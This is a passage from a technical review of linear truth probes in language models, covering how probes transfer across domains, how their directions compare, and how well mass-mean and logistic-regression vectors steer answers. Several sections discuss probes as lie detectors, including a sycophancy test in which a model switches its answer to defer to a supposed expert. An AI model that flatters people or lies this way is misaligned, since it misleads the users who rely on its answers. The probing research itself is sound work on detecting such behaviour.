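Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained logistic regression probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes trained on one of three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5.

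"Orthogonal" overstates that, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of around 0.02. More importantly, these probes have a different target from Marks and Tegmark's. When a model gives a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one, it has no stored truth value that would mark the answer as false. A probe can then detect only signs of uncertainty or difficulty, and there is no reason those should look the same in biology as in arithmetic.

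The two targets overlap. Bao and colleagues used a probe trained on plain factual statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fiction, or as moral judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

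In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie when the model switched. They kept only cases where the model had been fairly confident at first, but a model that defers to a physics professor may have changed its estimate rather than lied. The model switched less often when it was more confident, which is consistent with this explanation. Chat training also seems to lower the scores. Probes trained on the non-moral kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

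The prompt in the expectation-inverted set asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies in this set because they break the user's expectation, so the scores need more careful reading. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked compliance with the request would score 1. A result near 0.5 means the probes track neither consistently in this setting. This is a problem for lie detection, but it is different from failing to recognize a lie.

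Transfer can also fail when the format of a conversation changes. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

### Comparing probes by cosine

Ying and colleagues also showed why ordinary cosines are a poor guide to transfer. Their probes for definitional and empirical truth had a cosine near zero, yet one classified the other's statements with an AUROC of 0.99. They replaced the cosine between probe vectors w_A and w_B with

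w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is here the covariance of all the test activations, not the within-class covariance. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10), and the data have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, because the second coordinate dominates both vectors. The data hardly vary along that coordinate, though, so the probes rank statements almost identically, and the weighted version is +0.98. Real activations are similarly lopsided: Ying and colleagues' data had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192.

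Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity predicted transfer with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Some of this accuracy follows from the definition, because if w_B classifies the test data well, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with w_B's will too. The formula also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, so it can help explain transfer but cannot predict it for a domain without labels. The result weakens Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, which relies on ordinary cosines, but doesn't change their finding that probes failed to transfer.

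### What joint training shows

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, including both kinds of lying, it did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. Azizian and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same result. In their tests, joint training did only slightly worse than training a separate probe for each task.

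Both conclusions fit the data because a probe trained on several domains together can work without finding a truth direction that they share. If truth lies along v₁ in one domain and along an unrelated v₂ in another, the probe v₁ + v₂ works in both. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, as this account predicts.

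Leaving the target domain out of training is the more telling test. When Azizian and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped substantially on every task. However, six training tasks may be too few for probes to generalize. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets did generalize to new tasks.

Ying and colleagues got better evidence by erasing directions. They removed the information that linear probes use for one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others, and which ones depended on what had been erased. This suggests that several domains share some directions, while other directions belong to a single domain. This arrangement may be similar across models. Vicidomini compared fourteen small models and found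 that the angles between truth directions for different categories of fact followed a similar pattern in all 91 pairings, with a mean agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement noise.

Finally, Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what a model does. They added each direction to the output of one layer in Llama-8B and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer to a factual question and a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which changed the odds by about 5% and 7%. The directions mostly strengthened or weakened preferences that the model already had.

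Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions. The method may also have contributed, because their directions were the weights of trained classifiers, which can detect a feature well but be poor at changing it. They did not try mean-difference directions in this experiment.

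## Intervention tests: does moving along the direction change the model's answer?

A probe can classify statements well using information that doesn't influence the model's output. To test for influence, researchers shift the activations along a direction and see whether the output changes. Ying and colleagues found small effects when they used classifier weights as the direction. Marks and Tegmark compared such weights with mass-mean directions, and the difference in effect is their main argument for mass-mean probing.

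### The experiment

The prompt began with two labelled translations, one giving "goat" for "fruta" (FALSE) and one giving "meat" for "carne" (TRUE). A third translation followed, and then the words "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next token. They then ran the prompt again while changing the group (b) states, which are the activations that patching had identified near the end of the statement. They added a vector θ to each of these states if the third statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true.

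The vectors came from the same five training sets as in the transfer tests. None of those sets contains translations, so the experiment also tests how well each vector transfers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had tested their shifts on the same kind of data that produced them.

The normalized indirect effect (NIE) measures how far the answers moved:

NIE (false→true) = (F′ − F) / (T − F)

NIE (true→false) = (T′ − T) / (F − T)

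T and F are the average values of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements, and T′ and F′ are the same averages after the shift. Suppose true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.4. If the shift raises the false ones to 0.45, the NIE is (0.45 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. An NIE of 1 means the shift makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements without the shift.

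| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| cities + neg_cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| cities + neg_cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| cities + neg_cities | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
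| larger_than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| larger_than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| likely | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| likely | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

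When the probes were trained on cities and their negations, the mass-mean vector almost completely reversed LLaMA-2-13B's answers, while the logistic regression vector moved them a third to half of the way to a full reversal. The probes classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

Mass-mean probing has a large advantage over logistic regression at 13B and a small one at 70B. Averaged over the four true/false training sets and both kinds of shift, the normalized indirect effect (NIE) at 13B was 0.72 for mass-mean and 0.24 for logistic regression. At 70B, it was 0.83 for mass-mean and 0.79 for logistic regression. The gap is smaller at 70B partly because nearly every truth vector almost completely switched the larger model's judgment of true statements to false, which left little room for one method to beat another.

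Marks and Tegmark report that mass-mean probing did best in 7 of 8 conditions. This matches the table if each condition pairs one model with one true/false training set and averages the two kinds of shift. The exception is the cities training set with the 70B model. Without averaging, mass-mean probing beats logistic regression in 14 of 16 cells.

Shifting the 70B model's activations at the end of a translation changed its answers, even though patching had shown no sign that the model gathers information there. An intervention can therefore show that later layers respond to a signal at some position without showing that the model normally puts one there.

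Training on statements together with their opposites helped with cities but hurt with number comparisons. In the 13B model, the mass-mean NIE fell from .71 and .79 with larger_than alone to .26 and .53 with smaller_than added, although the probe trained on both datasets classified translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't settle on an explanation.

The split into t and a from the transfer tests suggests an explanation. The larger_than shift is t + a, where a is the part that reverses between "larger" and "smaller", and the pooled shift is t alone. Removing a weakened the effect, so a must have contributed to it, even though a supposedly represents only which number is bigger. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two comparison datasets separate along a common direction, so a is short compared with t, and pooling changed almost nothing. If this explanation is right, part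 of the 13B effect came from something other than a general truth feature.

### How the scaling favours mass-mean vectors

The vectors in the table also have different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weight vector w, the shift is θ = cw, and the rule requires

wᵀ(μ⁻ + cw) = wᵀμ⁺

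Since μ⁺ − μ⁻ = δ, this gives c = wᵀδ/|w|², and so

θ = (wᵀδ/|w|²) w

The logistic regression shift is the projection of δ onto the probe's direction, w. Its length is |δ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and δ. The mass-mean shift is δ itself, so the logistic regression shift is never longer, and it shrinks as φ grows.

In the two-dimensional example, δ is (2, 0) and logistic regression finds w = (1.1, −1). Projecting δ onto w gives about (1.10, −1.00), which has length 1.48, compared with 2 for δ. Its component along δ is 1.10, or 55% of the full gap. In general this share is cos² φ, where φ is the angle between δ and w, because the projection shortens δ by a factor of cos φ and taking the component along δ introduces the same factor again.

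Whether the shorter shift puts logistic regression at a disadvantage depends on how the later layers respond. It has the full effect if they weight the activation exactly as the logistic regression probe does, but only 55% of that effect if they respond only to movement along δ. The low scores at 13B are therefore good evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's weights to decide between TRUE and FALSE, but weaker evidence about how well the same direction would work with a larger shift.

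In the later paper *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the same step size had very different effects across truth probes, so they set the step size in standard deviations. They also measured how much more each shift changed the probability of correct tokens than that of random tokens, which helps distinguish an effect on truth from a general disturbance.

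The choice of method sometimes hardly matters because the directions nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the mean difference in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the logistic regression shift would move activations 88% as far along δ as the mean-difference shift at a cosine of 0.94, and 64% as far at 0.80.

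### A vector without truth in its training data

The results for the likely passages are hard to reconcile with a simple interpretation of the experiment. These passages have no truth values and produce poor truth probes, yet their mass-mean vector reached NIEs of .70 and .54 at 13B. The average of these two values is higher than that of every logistic regression vector in the smaller model, and higher than that of the mass-mean vector from the pooled number comparisons.

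Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may be responsible. They ran the interventions only on affirmative translations, where truth and probability correlate at .95. If the model treats probable text as more likely to be true, a vector that makes "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" look probable could push the answer towards TRUE.

Negated translations would be a useful test because the correlation between truth and probability is reversed in them. The vector should still make the model judge false statements as true if it works through truth, but should have no effect or the opposite effect if it works through probability. A random vector of the same length would be another useful control, since the table doesn't show how much an arbitrary vector would change the answers.

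The mass-mean vector computed from cities and neg_cities together outperformed the likely vector in all four columns. At 70B, it scored .95 for true→false, against .27 for the likely vector. The negated cities reverse the usual link between truth and probability, so pooling them with cities should remove much of any probability component from the vector. This is the best evidence in the table that something beyond probability affects the model's answers, but it comes from only one set of test statements.

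### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker dealt with the dose problem directly in 2026. They tested a continuous range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Here λI adds the constant λ to the diagonal of Σ, and the direction approaches δ as λ grows.

They measured how much each shift changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that caused the same amount of change. This kept a direction from scoring better just because it disturbed the model more. For truthfulness, they measured how much a shift widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a TruthfulQA question and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words against negative ones after the start of a restaurant-style review.

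Probing worked best with λ about equal to the average within-class variance per dimension, while steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to δ. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the answers only 21% to 64% as much as δ did.

So the advantage of δ doesn't come only from Marks and Tegmark's scaling. For the same side effect, Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the strongly adjusted directions as along δ. Marks and Tegmark's rule would have cut the shift along those directions to the length of δ times their cosine with it, which was 0.25 to 0.46. The rule can therefore exaggerate the gap several times over.

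These angles, about 63° to 76°, also make it plausible that the scaling effect partly explains the 13B result. For cities, the false→true scores were .13 and .77. An angle of 66° would produce that ratio if only movement along δ affected the score and the effect were proportional to that movement.

The result was less clear for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as δ, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than δ. But the probes used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

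Matching the texts also produced an exception for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as δ, mainly because δ's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Even in this case, the best steering directions lay closer to δ than the best probing directions did. That ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a separate sweep, so it is much better supported than the claim that δ is the best steering direction.

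The shifts in this study were also small. At the common side effect, δ raised the relative likelihood of the true answer by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8, which may not be enough to change the model's answer, whereas Marks and Tegmark's largest shifts almost completely reversed the answers. The rank order may differ between small and large shifts, although it held when Sadeghi and Becker evaluated their results at a quarter to four times the usual side effect.

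AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, provides similar evidence. Sadeghi and Becker summarize it as showing that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used to intervene.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried a direction for "unknown", computed from questions that a model could or could not answer correctly in six attempts. Shifting along δ towards "unknown" raised the rate at which models said "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on their uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on their confident ones. The best probe direction did about as well as δ in Qwen and Gemma, so the gap between probing and steering seems to depend on the concept. Few wrong answers became right, even where the model had produced the correct answer in another attempt.

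### Why an accurate probe can have no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe how a probe can put large weights on directions along which the activations hardly vary. This problem is separate from interference between features.

They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a true/false label. Along each principal component of the activations, the fitted weight is

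w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations and the target along that component, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the regularization, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the variance alone is in the denominator. A tiny accidental covariance then produces a large weight if the variance is tiny too.

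For example, with 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an unrelated component typically gets a weight of about 0.01 by chance if the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along it. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the typical weight is about 1.1. The probe then points mostly along directions that have little or no effect on the model's output.

Emneby and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They took the activation at the last token of a name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the one from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. The unregularized probe fitted the birth years best, but intervening with it left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitably regularized probe reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained directly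 to change the output did only slightly better, at 6.4.

Testing a probe on new data may not show whether steering with it works. In a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the unregularized probe had about a tenth of the regularized probe's error on held-out data, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

This gives another reason to expect δ to steer well. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target, which for a true/false label is proportional to δ. The mass-mean direction is therefore the limit of increasing regularization. In Emneby and colleagues' experiments, interventions worked best at an intermediate λ, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering direction often lies a little short of δ.

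The theory covers regression on continuous targets, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic regression to future work. But the penalty matters there too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a logistic regression truth probe had a training accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00 with a strong penalty or none, but used different features depending on the penalty. Training accuracy therefore can't be used to choose a penalty that gives a useful steering direction.

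*The Geometry of Truth* doesn't state the penalty used for its logistic regression results, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13B gap comes from weak regularization. Poulis and colleagues trained similar probes, centred and without a bias term, with a weight decay of 0.1. The *geometry of truth* code repository has separate files for the probes and the interventions, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with several penalties and vectors of equal length.

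Regularized logistic regression can steer a model to some extent. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the weights of such a probe to the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect", 56% without a shift, and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, which rules out general disturbance of the activations as the cause. However, the effect is modest, and the probe came from the same dataset as the questions.

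### When no direction helps

A mean difference can also fail as a steering direction. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. Yet shifting the activations along a vector did not consistently improve the model's reasoning, whether the vector came from a probe, a mean difference or direct optimization for correct answers.

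Even the optimized vectors failed, so the choice between logistic regression and δ was probably not the obstacle. The task also differs from Marks and Tegmark's, where a shift only has to change one judgement that the model is about to report, from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Solving a puzzle requires the model to find the right sequence of operations, and a signal that the current attempt is going well doesn't contain that sequence.
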